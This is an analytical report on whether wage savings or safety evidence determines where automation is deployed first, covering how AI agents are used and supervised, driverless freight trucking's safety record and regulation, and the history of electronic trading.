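High pay makes it more tempting for firms to skip checking an AI's work. If a check takes two hours, it costs $40 when the checker earns $20 an hour and $400 when the checker earns $200. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm will pay for the $40 check only if it prevents more than $160 of expected harm, and for the $400 check only if it prevents more than $1,600. Wages can therefore lead firms to use unchecked AI even if well-paid work takes no longer to check than other work. The temptation is no greater in the better-paid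 job if its errors do ten times as much damage, which is plausible for some professions but not all.

Past automation could also have created a link between labor costs and difficulty of checking. If machines took over the easily checked work long ago, the work that people are still paid to do should be harder to check. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which has some bearing on this, scores 19,265 task descriptions by how far they consist of carrying out work rather than judging it. Occupations heavy in execution have been declining, but this reflects a long-running difference between broad families of occupations that predates AI. From 2022 to 2025, these occupations did shrink faster in sectors that had adopted AI early, but the effect was not significant in the more demanding statistical tests.

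People also still do plenty of easily checked work. Payroll clerks, proofreaders and data entry workers all had jobs in 2025, decades after offices adopted computers. Some cost too little to be worth replacing, and others worked for firms that never got around to replacing them.

### Software and call centers

Software is the clearest counterexample to a link between pay and difficulty of checking. Programmers are well paid and much of their work is easy to test, so a firm can find large savings there in work it can check. Tests don't catch everything, though, and an agent with access to a live database can do damage that no one wrote a test for.

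Call center workers, unlike software developers, earn little, so the savings come from the number of workers. If a company employs 5,000 of them at $35,000 a year each, automating a fifth of the calls would save $35 million a year, while a hospital group that replaced 50 specialists at $400,000 each would save $20 million. Most call center errors also do little harm. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a delivery can call again, and the company can reverse a mistaken refund.

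Companies have begun to use AI agents for some of this work. Some of the agents that Anthropic rated as highly independent sorted customer service requests. If labor savings drew AI into this work, they drew it to a place where most failures are minor, which weakens the second part of the claim.

### A ranking of occupations

To find out whether higher-paid work is generally harder to check, we need to rank all occupations by that difficulty rather than rely on individual cases. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) came close to such a ranking in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, which examines which tasks suit reinforcement learning. In this training method, an AI model attempts a task many times and receives a reward for good results. It works best where a computer can score results easily and often.

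An AI model assessed 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations. Tasks that need a human body scored zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how objectively someone can verify the result, how easily a computer can simulate the setting, and how soon feedback arrives. The index is the average rating, rescaled so that all ones give 0 and all tens give 100. Two other AI models produced almost the same ranking of occupations.

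Data entry keyers had the highest score, 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. The average score rose from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 42.7 in the eighth, then fell to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. Once Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink accounted for seniority, they found no clear relationship between an occupation's score and its average salary. Seniority mattered more, with jobs in the middle of the hierarchy scoring 42.9 and executives 34.2.

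If well-paid work were generally harder to check, the scores should have fallen steadily as pay rose. But the zeros for physical work make this comparison less informative. Washing dishes scores zero because software can't do physical tasks, even though anyone can see whether a plate is clean. Such zeros lower the scores of low-paid jobs that involve a lot of physical work. Among desk jobs alone, pay and difficulty of checking could still rise together.

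One group of occupations provides some evidence that expensive labor draws automation to work that is hard to check. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with an older measure of how much a language model can speed up each occupation's tasks. Some occupations, including medical scientists, musicians and chief executives, rank high on the older measure but low on the index. People in this group earn $122,970 on average, compared with $93,783 across all jobs. AI can save them time, but success in their work is often hard to define or simulate. But the group covers only 5.4% of jobs, and chief executives make up almost half of it. Some of its low index scores also come from laboratory work and patient care, which require a physical body.

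At the other extreme, some jobs suit reinforcement learning better than the older measure would suggest, including those of air traffic controllers, nuclear reactor operators and power dispatchers. Instruments give these workers immediate feedback, and the result of each action is usually clear. Yet a reactor can run normally for years without showing how often an AI operator would cause an accident. A high score therefore means that developers can train a system effectively, but they may still be unable to show that it is safe.

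Automation may favor easily checked work more over time. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automating a task produces data that improve the AI, which makes it worth using for more of that task. As Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink summarize the argument, tasks with verifiable results and frequent feedback generate the most useful data. AI would then keep improving fastest at work that is easy to check, whatever that work pays. Wages still affect timing, because a developer has to pay for a training environment before earning anything from it. To cover that expense, the developer needs a task that many people do at high enough wages. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that some high-scoring occupations are poorly paid, which weakens the business case for automating them.

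### Where people use AI agents

Data on AI agents suggest that people have handed over more software work than any other kind. Software engineering made up nearly half of the 998,481 agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its programming interface, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted the tools available to agents instead of their actions. The tools came from public collections of programs that follow the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting agents to other software. Of the 177,436 tools, 67% were for software and other computing work, and programs mainly for such work received 90% of downloads.

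Stein also compared these figures with data from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, and from Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent.

| Source | What it counts | Computer and mathematical work | Office and administrative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| World workforce | Workers | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Comet | Requests | 30.4% | 5.0% |
| Anthropic's programming interface | Usage | 51.7% | 15.1% |
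| OpenRouter | Text processed | 58.0% | 3.0% |
| Public agent tools | Downloads | 92.0% | 1.1% |

Computing work makes up a far larger share of every source than of the world's workforce, but that share varies widely between sources. Downloads overstate it because programmers are the people most likely to download a public tool. Anthropic's sample also overstates it because each file edit counts as an action, and a coding agent may make dozens of edits to finish one job.

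Private use may look different. In a survey Stein cites of 69 people who build or run agents, the most common field of work was technology at 48%, followed by finance and banking at 44%, while 17% named legal compliance. A bank's internal agent doesn't appear in a public collection of tools, and it appears in Anthropic's data only if it runs on an Anthropic model. The survey is small, but it gives reason to doubt that agents are absent from fields where work is hard to check.

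Agents are also getting more tools that can change things, for example by editing a file or sending an email. These tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The rest only read or analyze information. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser, drove most of the growth. An agent can use the same browser tool to order lunch or to transfer a company's savings, so a download is weak evidence of what work the tool will do.

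Stein measured the stakes of each occupation with an O\*NET survey in which workers report how their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation. Most tools for taking action belonged to occupations in the middle of this scale. Finance was an exception, with many more of these tools than one would expect given its high stakes. The number of programs that let agents make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools usually covered the less dangerous parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, processed images but didn't authorize prescriptions.

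Finance seems to be weak evidence for the claim, even though it pays well and Anthropic lists it among the fields where output is hard to verify. Sending a payment never took much labor, so payment tools don't save much by themselves. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, which anyone can move without a bank's approval, so ease of access may explain their growth better than wages do. Stein's scale also measures how much a decision matters rather than how hard it is to check.

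### How much agents do alone

Humans are probably involved in less of agents' work than Anthropic's figure of 73% suggests. When staff checked the classifications made by the company's model, Claude, its labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. At least 27% of the actions therefore probably had no human involvement. The 0.8% of actions that looked irreversible still amount to about 8,000 in this sample.

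Claude also rated actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. Few groups of actions scored high on both. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real. The ratings are consistent with people keeping control of riskier work, but a model's judgment of risk is weak evidence for that.

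In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

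Experience with the agent probably explains this change better than labor savings alone, because a programmer's wage is much the same in the first session as in the 750th. That experience is informal safety evidence. A few hundred sessions can reveal common mistakes but miss rare ones, and some users may have grown tired of approving things. Anthropic warns that supervision may develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work requires the same expertise as doing it.

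A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It is larger than many studies of agents but covers only coding, so it can't show whether people have started to give agents the same freedom in other work. Of the practitioners in the survey Stein cites, 68% restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person had to step in.

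### Pay and the spread of agents

Only Lee and colleagues relate agents directly to pay. They started from 3.8 million instruction files in public code repositories and kept the 887,568 that were in English, concerned work and had a usable description. They used a language model to convert each description and each O\*NET task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An occupation's score is the average similarity between its tasks and all the files, with more weight on its more important tasks.

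Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041. Half of all occupations fell between 0.09 and 0.12. The score averages over all the files, so it measures how much an occupation resembles the typical shared file, not how many people in the occupation use agents.

The scores followed what AI can do more closely than what people already ask chatbots to do. They had a correlation of 0.56 with an earlier version of Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index and 0.26 with a measure of conversations with Claude. This suggests that people build agents for work with clear results and frequent feedback. But part of the 0.56 correlation is less informative, since both the scores and the index rank physical work lowest.

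Pay was also associated with the score, but the direction depended on education. Lee and colleagues compared occupations that existing AI tools could help equally. Among those that normally require a bachelor's degree, twice the wage was associated with a score about 0.025 higher. That is about a sixth of the difference between oral surgeons and computer programmers, but nearly the full range covering the middle half of occupations. Among those that require a master's degree or more, twice the wage was associated with a score about 0.013 lower. A second collection of about 53,000 files from another marketplace gave very similar results.

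The reversal could mean that the difficulty of checking holds back agents in the most expensive work. Lee and colleagues suggest that this work depends on judgment nobody can write down in advance, or that professionals could write it down but prefer to keep control of it. They can't tell which is right. The reversal could also arise because some highly paid work is manual. The lowest-scoring occupations include several kinds of surgeon and dentist, who need long training, earn a great deal and work with their hands. Lee and colleagues controlled for how much AI tools could help, but that may not fully remove the effect of manual work.

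### Implications for the claim

The second part of the claim, that large savings tend to occur where work is hard to check, has little support across the economy. The best available ranking shows no clear relationship between salary and how easily AI can learn the work from feedback. Software and call centers also offer large savings, and their work is fairly easy to check or its errors are mild. A link among highly paid professionals is more plausible, but the evidence comes from a small group of occupations and a measure that mixes how hard the work is to check with whether it requires a body.

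Some work is nevertheless both expensive and hard to check. Even if these traits were unrelated, a ninth of occupations would be in the top third for both. The total wage bill would then be a poor guide to which domains are dangerous, and one would have to examine each domain separately.

The first part, that savings predict deployment order better than readiness does, remains untested. The studies of patents, robots and farms show that labor costs influence automation, but agents have spread most in software, where savings and ease of checking both favor them. A test would compare the date a use met a safety standard with the date it was deployed, but none of the agent data include the first date or whether anyone had set a standard.

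## Did driverless freight follow the wage bill or the safety evidence?

The average cost of running a truck in the United States reached a record $2.336 per mile in 2025, according to the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2026), the trucking industry's research body. Drivers' pay and benefits made up $1.028 of that, or 44%. Aurora uses ATRI's numbers to promote its product in its *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025), which lists labor costs of about $1 per mile among the industry's structural problems.

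From 2027 Aurora plans to sell its system mainly by subscription. The carrier will own the truck and pay Aurora for each mile the system drives. The target price is more than $0.85 per mile, or more than $2 for a full service in which Aurora runs and insures the truck, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site. The $2 price fits the forecast in Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that about 200 trucks would bring in $80 million a year. That is $400,000 per truck, or 200,000 miles at $2 per mile.

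At $0.85 per mile, a carrier would save 17.8 cents per mile, or 17% of what it pays a driver. An average truck covers 85,991 miles a year, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), which makes the saving about $15,300 per truck. This is large for general truckload carriers, whose operating margins were below 1% in 2025, or less than 2.4 cents per mile. But 17.8 cents is closer to a maximum, because $0.85 is the bottom of Aurora's target range and the carrier would still pay people to inspect and fuel the truck.

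Aurora would collect the other 83% of the driver's pay, so most of the labor savings would go to the company that decides when its system is safe enough to drive alone.

### Longer hours on the road

American truck drivers may drive at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off, but a driverless truck can keep going. Aurora's route between Fort Worth and Phoenix is more than 1,000 miles long, farther than one driver can legally go in a shift. The company also planned to haul sand for the Texas oil industry for over 20 hours a day, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). By spring 2026, the trucks it ran for the carrier Werner averaged more than 4,000 miles a week. Aurora projects that this pace would amount to at least 225,000 miles a year, 2.6 times the industry average.

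Suppose a carrier hauls freight 225,000 miles a year. ATRI puts the cost of buying or leasing a truck at 28.3 cents per mile. The table is based on the assumption that a driverless truck costs the carrier no more per year than an ordinary one, however far it drives.

| | Human drivers | Aurora subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks needed | 2.6 | 1 |
| Cost of driving | $231,300 | $191,250 |
| Cost of trucks | $63,700 | $24,300 |
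| Total | $295,000 | $215,550 |

About half of the saving comes from owning fewer trucks. That part of the saving would be smaller in practice, because a truck that covers 2.6 times the distance wears out sooner. Longer hours matter most to carriers with more freight than they can move, since each extra load brings in revenue as well as cutting costs.

An analyst asked Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, whether customers wanted more capacity, better use of their trucks or lower driver costs. Urmson answered that it was "much more the first two," according to Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He has a reason to play down wages, since Aurora's customers still employ thousands of drivers. Much of the gain from running trucks for longer hours is also a labor saving, because a carrier can already run a truck nearly around the clock if it can find and pay a second driver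 to take turns with the first.

Market conditions in 2025 don't suggest that a driver shortage determined when Aurora launched. Driver pay rose more slowly than inflation that year. On average, 10% of carriers' trucks had no driver, and ATRI says many trucks were parked for lack of freight. A carrier with idle trucks gains little from running one of them for 20 hours a day. But development takes years, so the tighter labor market of the early 2020s may have influenced the investment that led to the launch.

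Aurora's accounts don't show savings yet. In the second quarter of 2026, its hauling business brought in $2 million and cost $7 million to run, and the company's total operating loss was $266 million. Investors are funding the company for savings they expect later. The wage bill can still influence which driverless vehicles are deployed first, because those expectations determine which kinds get financed.

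### From mines to highways

Driverless trucks first went into regular service in mines. In 2008 the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu deployed them at the Gabriela Mistral copper mine in Chile. A mine's operator controls the whole site and can keep pedestrians out, fit every other vehicle with a tracking device and close a road after a near miss. Even so, a driverless truck and a manned water cart collided at a Western Australian mine in 2014.

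The savings in mines are large, because a truck that runs day and night in a remote desert would otherwise need several well-paid drivers. The early start of driverless trucks in mines therefore fits the explanations based on savings, ease of verification and legal permission, since the trucks stay off public roads. Ports are similar, and Paxton describes a Shanghai company, Westwell, that builds autonomous trucks for them.

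Robotaxis reached public roads before heavy trucks did. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, more than four years before Aurora's first driverless deliveries. In September 2026, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Whether labor savings predict that order depends on whether they are measured per mile or in total. A taxi driver who costs $20 an hour and averages 15 miles per hour costs $1.33 per mile, which is more than a truck driver costs. But the United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, so freight has a much larger total wage bill.

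Safety explains the order more directly. Paxton points out that highways are easier than city streets for human drivers but harder for automated ones, because high speed leaves less time to react and makes mistakes more destructive. A truck also takes much longer to stop than a car and may block several lanes if it breaks down.

Investors still moved into highway freight early, backing a wave of companies about ten years ago that planned to automate long-haul trucking. Paxton reports that Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, another company bought Embark after its value collapsed, TuSimple retreated from the United States, and Waymo and Uber abandoned their truck projects. The wage bill helps explain why so many companies tried, but it didn't make the technical and safety problems easier to solve.

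Kodiak provides the best comparison because it has worked on both kinds of road. It began with interstate freight, then turned to hauling sand for the oil industry in the Permian Basin, where its trucks have run without drivers since December 2024. It plans to return to the highway by the end of 2026, with five trucks carrying IKEA's goods along 219 miles of Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston (Wallace, 2026, *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) reported that the company was still nearing that launch on December 1.

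Kodiak automated oilfield sand hauling first, although it is a smaller and slower market than long-haul trucking, which Kodiak expects to account for most of its trucks eventually. That order fits ease of verification better than total savings. But oilfields offer good savings too, so this isn't a clean test. Sand has to arrive day and night, and a truck that doesn't have to stop for a driver's rest can deliver about twice as much.

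### Who was in the cab

Aurora started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025 with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer in the front seat at the request of the trucks' manufacturer, Paccar, which was concerned about prototype parts, according to Trucking Dive. Aurora maintained that its system didn't need the observer (Transport Topics, *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*, 2025).

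Aurora's *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports just over 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2025. A year later, the total was nearly 440,000. An observer rode along for nearly all of those miles, because the trucks that run without one entered service only around July 2026. If the observer could have taken the wheel in an emergency, the miles are better evidence about supervised autonomy than about trucks with empty cabs.

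| Operator | Where its vehicles drive themselves | Latest count | Person on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Highways in the southern United States | About 25 trucks in July 2026; nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June | An observer for nearly all of those miles; nobody in the newest trucks |
| Kodiak | Oilfield roads in the Permian Basin | 37 trucks and about 58,000 paid hours by the end of September 2026 | Nobody |
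| Waymo | Mostly city streets | More than 200 million miles by February 2026 | Passengers only |

Kodiak's hours come from CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), which summarizes the company's latest safety report. Even at an average of 20 miles per hour, those hours would amount to more than a million miles, but on slow roads with little other traffic.

Aurora reports no collisions that it attributes to its system, which leaves out any crash it blames on somebody else. Outsiders can check this claim against the crash reports that companies must file for automated vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for vehicle safety.

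Paccar's request is evidence against the claim that labor savings determine when the human leaves the cab. Aurora gave up those savings on its trucks for more than a year because Paccar, a supplier, had doubts. But at the average driver's rate, observers for 440,000 miles would cost only about $450,000, a tiny fraction of Aurora's losses in one quarter. Kodiak aims to have 5,000 trucks by the end of 2029. If each drove 225,000 miles a year, keeping a person in every cab would cost about $1.2 billion annually, and Kodiak might be less willing to do so at a supplier's request.

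When the observers left, Aurora also began using new trucks from a different manufacturer, International, with new software and a second generation of sensors and computers. Nearly all of the 440,000 miles come from the older trucks, which Aurora is retiring. Aurora planned to grow from about 25 trucks in July to 200 by the end of the year.

### What 440,000 miles can prove

Turned around, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives the highest crash rate that is still compatible with a clean record. For small rates, the limit *p* per mile after *n* miles without a fatal crash, at 95% confidence, is

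*p* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5% chance of such a clean record.

The limit for 440,000 miles is 682 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Federal crash statistics for 2021 imply that large trucks had about 1.6. Aurora's record therefore can't rule out a rate more than 400 times that of human drivers, though such a high rate may be very unlikely for other reasons.

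Human drivers would have had a 99.3% chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash. A system ten times as deadly would have had a 93% chance, and one a hundred times as deadly about an even chance.

Aurora's trucks would have to drive about 188 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the limit down to 1.6. At 225,000 miles per truck each year, that would take 25 trucks 33 years, 200 trucks a little over four years and 1,000 trucks ten months. The real requirement is probably higher, because it takes more miles to show that a machine matches human drivers when those drivers are safer. ATRI reports that the fatal crash rate for heavy trucks was 13.9% lower in 2024 than in 2019, and interstates have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

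Even a very good system would probably fail this test. Trucks twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 fatal crashes over 188 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none. Many fatal truck crashes begin with another driver's mistake, and no software can avoid all of them. A fairer test would allow some fatal crashes, but it would need even more miles.

### Using less severe crashes

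Developers can learn sooner from less severe crashes, which are far more common. The table applies the same calculation to three kinds of crash, using approximate rates from the 2021 federal statistics. The last column assumes 200 trucks that each drive 225,000 miles a year.

| Kind of crash | Rate per 100 million truck miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.6 | 188 million | 4.2 years |
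| Causing injury | 35 | 8.6 million | 10 weeks |
| Any that police record | 160 | 1.9 million | 15 days |

Aurora's 440,000 miles fall short on all three. Human drivers would have had about an even chance of covering that distance without a police-reported crash.

But Aurora could have met the standard for injuries before it removed the observers. Observers for 8.6 million miles would cost about $9 million at the average driver's rate, around 3% of Aurora's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026. Engineers would have to examine each intervention and estimate what would have happened without it, because an observer who takes the wheel may prevent a crash that the test is meant to count.

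Observers' wages therefore can't explain why Aurora didn't wait. Delay would have been more expensive, because Aurora expected to use about $200 million in cash per quarter and needed to run trucks with empty cabs to show customers and investors that the product works. The labor savings that customers expect in the future may have contributed to this pressure.

Counting less severe crashes is also an imperfect substitute for counting deaths. Human truck drivers have about 22 injury crashes for every fatal one. Suppose an automated truck avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to recognize an obstacle at full speed, and so has only five injury crashes for every fatal one. If it halved the human rate of injury crashes, to 17.5 per 100 million miles, it would have 3.5 fatal crashes over the same distance, more than twice the human rate.

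### Simulation and robotaxis

Simulation can put a truck through dangerous situations thousands of times without hurting anyone. In July 2026, a car ran a red light in Fort Worth and hit an Aurora truck that an experienced human was driving. Aurora fed the truck's sensor records into a simulation and concluded that its system had detected the car nearly six seconds before the collision and would have slowed in time.

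The example shows how developers can learn from crashes their systems didn't cause. It is weak evidence of overall safety, because Aurora chose to publicize a case that favors its product. A convincing analysis would cover every serious conflict the trucks encountered, including those in which the system would have done worse than the driver. A simulation also represents only the situations its designers know how to model. In November 2026, according to Wallace, Kodiak still had to validate its simulations by checking that their results match what happens on real roads.

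Robotaxis have a much longer record. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that the company's robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. This is good evidence that an automated vehicle can be safer than human drivers in cities. Trucks present most of the same engineering problems, such as recognizing other vehicles and coping with a failed sensor.

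A robotaxi's crash rate can't substitute for a truck's. A fully loaded truck may weigh 80,000 pounds, and at 65 miles per hour it has about 75 times the kinetic energy of a 5,000-pound car at 30. Results may not carry over between companies either. In October 2023, when Waymo and its competitor Cruise were both operating in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian there after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

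### What a safety case contains

Developers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Aurora's safety case begins with the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides this into claims about how well the system drives, how it handles faults, how the company learns from experience, how the vehicle withstands misuse and attacks, and whether the company deserves trust. Engineers divide each claim further until they can support every part with evidence.

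For example, the safety case would have to show that if a front tire bursts at full speed, the truck detects the burst, stays in its lane and reaches a safe place to stop. Track tests can show this for some speeds and loads, and simulation can cover others. But if the engineers overlook a danger, they won't collect any evidence about it.

This method lets a company find serious faults before they kill anyone, which counting crashes can't do. It may also justify expanding to a new road without hundreds of millions of miles of testing. Aurora approved driverless operation between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of starting supervised trips there. Six weeks of driving can't establish a fatal-crash rate, so Aurora must rely on the new highway being similar to those it already knows.

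Aurora sometimes keeps its trucks off the road for safety, even though it loses revenue when they sit idle. Bad weather limited its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, and the company expanded into rain, fog and heavy wind only after testing a new version of its software. This is evidence that Aurora's own safety judgments restrain deployment, at least while its fleet is small.

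Kodiak publishes a percentage that tracks its progress toward a complete safety case for highways. The figure was 91% when the company reported its second-quarter results, 93% in early September (Kodiak AI, 2026), and 99% by the end of October. It measures how much of the planned work Kodiak has finished, not how safe the truck is. The remaining work included checks of the primary and backup controls.

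Kodiak has promised not to start driverless highway service until the safety case is complete. It has also promised investors that service will start by the end of 2026. It can keep both promises if the safety case is complete by then. A launch on schedule would therefore reveal little about which promise matters more to Kodiak, but a delay for safety reasons would be good evidence that the safety case constrains the launch date.

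The developer writes the safety case, sets the acceptable level of risk and decides whether the evidence meets it. Outside experts may review the work, and Aurora reports that a third party has validated its safety case. UL 4600, the main American standard for safety cases, specifies what they should cover but sets no maximum crash rate. An outside reviewer can therefore confirm that a safety case is thorough without confirming that the truck is safer than a human driver.

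When the observers left, Aurora had not publicly shown that its trucks were ready in the sense defined at the start. It may have met a standard of its own, but outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was complete by the launch date unless the company publishes both the standard and the evidence.

### Texas, California and Washington

Texas passed a law in 2017 that let companies operate driverless vehicles without a special permit. Under a 2025 law, they need authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Companies qualify largely by certifying that their vehicles can obey traffic laws and come to a safe stop after a fault. They don't have to show statistically that the vehicles are safe before they get the authorization, though the state can withdraw it later.

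California kept heavy autonomous trucks off its public roads until 2026. Kodiak's August permit allows testing only with a driver on board (Kodiak AI, 2026). The company then began hauling freight between Fresno and Los Angeles, in what it called the state's first autonomous commercial delivery. Companies must complete further stages before they can remove the driver and sell the service.

California's April 2025 draft rules required 500,000 miles of testing for heavy trucks at each stage, and companies had to submit a safety case. That much driving should expose common faults. By the 3/*n* rule, however, 500,000 miles without a fatal crash would still be consistent with a rate of up to 600 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. California requires more evidence than Texas, but its mileage requirement is also far too small to establish a fatal crash rate.

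Aurora's trucks began driving themselves in Texas in 2025, while California still required a driver in late 2026. This difference is strong evidence that legal permission affects deployment order, because Aurora had the same safety record in both states and drivers' wages are no lower in California. California's caution can't reflect better knowledge of the trucks' safety, since the trucks hadn't driven enough miles in either state to measure it.

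The Teamsters' lawsuit against California's new rules concerns wages as well as safety. A union that wants to protect its members' jobs can still be right that the safety evidence is thin. The Teamsters had already backed bills that would have required a trained person in every heavy autonomous truck. The legislature passed them in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Such a requirement would eliminate most of the labor savings even if later evidence showed that the trucks were safer with no one on board, but it could prevent deaths if they turned out to be more dangerous.

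Federal law doesn't require approval of a truck's driving software before the truck goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. An older rule unrelated to driving software has slowed driverless trucks. It requires someone to place warning devices on the road behind a truck that breaks down, which can't be done by a truck with no one aboard.

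In May 2026 a U.S. House committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a transportation bill that would allow warning lights mounted on the cab instead. It would also create a national framework for autonomous trucks and help replace the current mix of state rules. Depending on the final text, Congress could open the whole country to driverless trucks on terms like those in Texas, or require companies in every state to publish the level of safety they claim and their evidence for it before they remove the driver.

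## Was trading automated to save labor, and can its safety be checked?

Stock and futures exchanges automated decades before trucking companies did, so economists can look back on nearly the whole process. Exchanges replaced the trading floor, where brokers shouted bids and offers, with computers that match buyers to sellers. Trading firms wrote programs that decide what to buy or sell, how much and when. These programs place orders without a person approving each one, but most follow fixed rules and have little in common with today's AI.

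### Who wanted the machines

Domowitz (2010), in *Liquidity, Transactions Costs, and Reintermediation in Electronic Markets*, cites estimates that a trading floor cost $200 million to $400 million to set up, while an automated system cost $10 million to $100 million and was cheaper to run. If such savings had determined when exchanges automated, those with the biggest floors should have automated first.

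*The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading* (Gorham, 2011) lists the first ten derivatives exchanges to become fully electronic, between 1984 and 1993. Eight of them were new and had no trading floor to close. The older exchanges belonged to their members, who earned commissions as intermediaries in every trade and didn't want to give them up. Toronto's stock exchange built an electronic matching system in 1977 but used it only for inactive stocks, and took another 20 years to automate fully. Tokyo adapted Toronto's system in 1982 but kept clerks to match the orders by hand.

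Competition eventually forced the old exchanges to change. In 1990 a group of German banks opened an electronic exchange, the DTB, and listed futures on German government bonds, a contract that already traded heavily on the floor of London's LIFFE exchange. The banks were spread over five cities and couldn't agree on where to put a floor, which is partly why they chose screens. LIFFE held two-thirds of the market for years. Then American regulators let the DTB place terminals in the United States, the DTB cut its fees, and by the end of 1998 it had taken almost all of LIFFE's business in the contract.

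American stock trading was also slow to automate. In 2002 Peterffy and Battan, two executives of an electronic brokerage, asked why it lagged when almost every other industry was rushing to cut costs with computers (*Why Haven't Dealers and Exchanges More Fully Automated the Handling and Execution of Orders?*). According to *Financial Regulation and Automation Adoption* (Tremacoldi-Rossi, 2021), the turning point was Regulation NMS, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) passed in 2005. The rules require brokers to send orders to the market with the best price, but count only prices at which a computer can trade immediately, so an exchange that relied on floor traders would have lost orders. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade faster than any person can, went from 20% of American share volume in 2005 to over 60% in 2009.

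Employment in stock trading fell by 60,000 after 2007, and Tremacoldi-Rossi estimates that stock traders became 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to have a job than bond traders and investment advisers, whose markets were less automated. But firms also tripled their annual technology investment between 2005 and 2010, to $30 billion. Wage savings alone would have covered the extra $20 billion only if each lost job had cost about $333,000 a year. This comparison is rough because the $30 billion includes technology for other purposes, but it suggests that firms expected to gain from more than a smaller payroll.

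Speed was one such gain. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) examined races in London share trading, in which several firms try to be first to trade on the same news. A typical race lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races make up about 20% of trading volume. By the paper's estimate, about $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets. A person needs around a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long as a typical race. No human could do this work at any wage, so automating it saves no labor.

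Investors gained from cheaper trading, though automation alone didn't guarantee a better price. The New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes in 2003, switching stocks over in groups. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used this staggered change to separate the effect of trading programs from other changes. The spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell, narrowed for large companies. Domowitz reports that automation lowered costs by $33 to $46 on a $10,000 trade. But *Automated Versus Floor Trading* compared similar companies and found that a $10,000 trade cost $14 more on the automated Paris exchange than on New York's floor.

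Some of this gain to investors was a labor saving, because the spread and the commissions had paid middlemen. This is the best argument that wages drove automation in trading. But those middlemen controlled the old exchanges and delayed automation for years, and it came after new competitors and a new regulation arrived. Trading therefore counts against the first part of the claim, that labor savings predict the order of deployment. It also doesn't support the idea that firms waited until the technology was ready. Regulation NMS rewarded fast execution without requiring anyone to show that trading programs were safe.

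### Why past prices prove little

A firm usually tests a trading strategy by working out what it would have earned on past prices. Luck can make a worthless strategy look good. If each of 100 worthless strategies has a 5% chance of passing the test, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will pass. A firm can reduce this risk by saving some of the data for a final test, but the risk returns if it uses that data more than once.

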